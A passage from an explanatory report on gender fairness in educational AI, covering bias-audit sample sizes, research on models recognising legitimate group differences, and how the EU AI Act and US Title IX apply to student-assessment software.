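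Checking calibration and error rates requires real results from many students, whereas swapping names requires none. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 6.0 and 4.4 percent in the example above, a study would need about 3,300 unqualified boys and 3,300 unqualified girls. Hardly any school has that many, so districts or suppliers would have to combine data from several schools. They would also have to record students' gender, even if the software never uses it in a prediction. Baker and colleagues recommend using demographic data for such checks.

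### Recognising real differences

Training a model to always treat girls and boys the same can also cause errors. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model should sometimes distinguish between groups. For instance, it should say that compulsory military service in the United States applies to men and not to women. They wrote 16,000 questions about such cases and tested ten models. Their results suggest that existing methods for reducing bias may make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

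*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes another cause, which is that models may be able to recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Its method asks a model to identify any relevant difference first and then decide what follows from it. Across four sets of questions and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision straight away.

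Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value and from mere correlations, a distinction that is also useful in mathematics. If a head teacher asks a model whether boys outscored girls in the latest PISA test, the correct answer is that they did in most countries, and it would be wrong to answer that the scores were equal. The head might use that answer to look for causes or to plan support for girls. If the head asks whether Jack will do better than Emma, gender is only weakly correlated with the result, and the two students' own work is much better evidence. A model can report the gap accurately without using it to predict either student's result.

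### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a student should receive. Software that assigns students to an advanced class could well qualify, but the law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every AI system in education is high-risk.

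Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also makes some audits easier because, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias.

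In the United States, the main law is Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Software that predicts different results for a girl and a boy with the same record because of their gender carries an obvious legal risk. That could include software that uses gender only to improve its calibration.

The law is less clear about a rule that ignores gender but disadvantages one group in practice. In the New York scholarship case, the court held that unequal results could violate Title IX without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Disparate Impact Case* also describes a federal admissions regulation. It bars schools from using a test that puts one sex at a disproportionate disadvantage unless the test validly predicts success and no less discriminatory alternative exists.

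But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue to enforce similar regulations under the law on race and national origin. FindLaw warns that the same reasoning could apply to Title IX, so a student today might not win a case like the New York one by showing unequal results alone.
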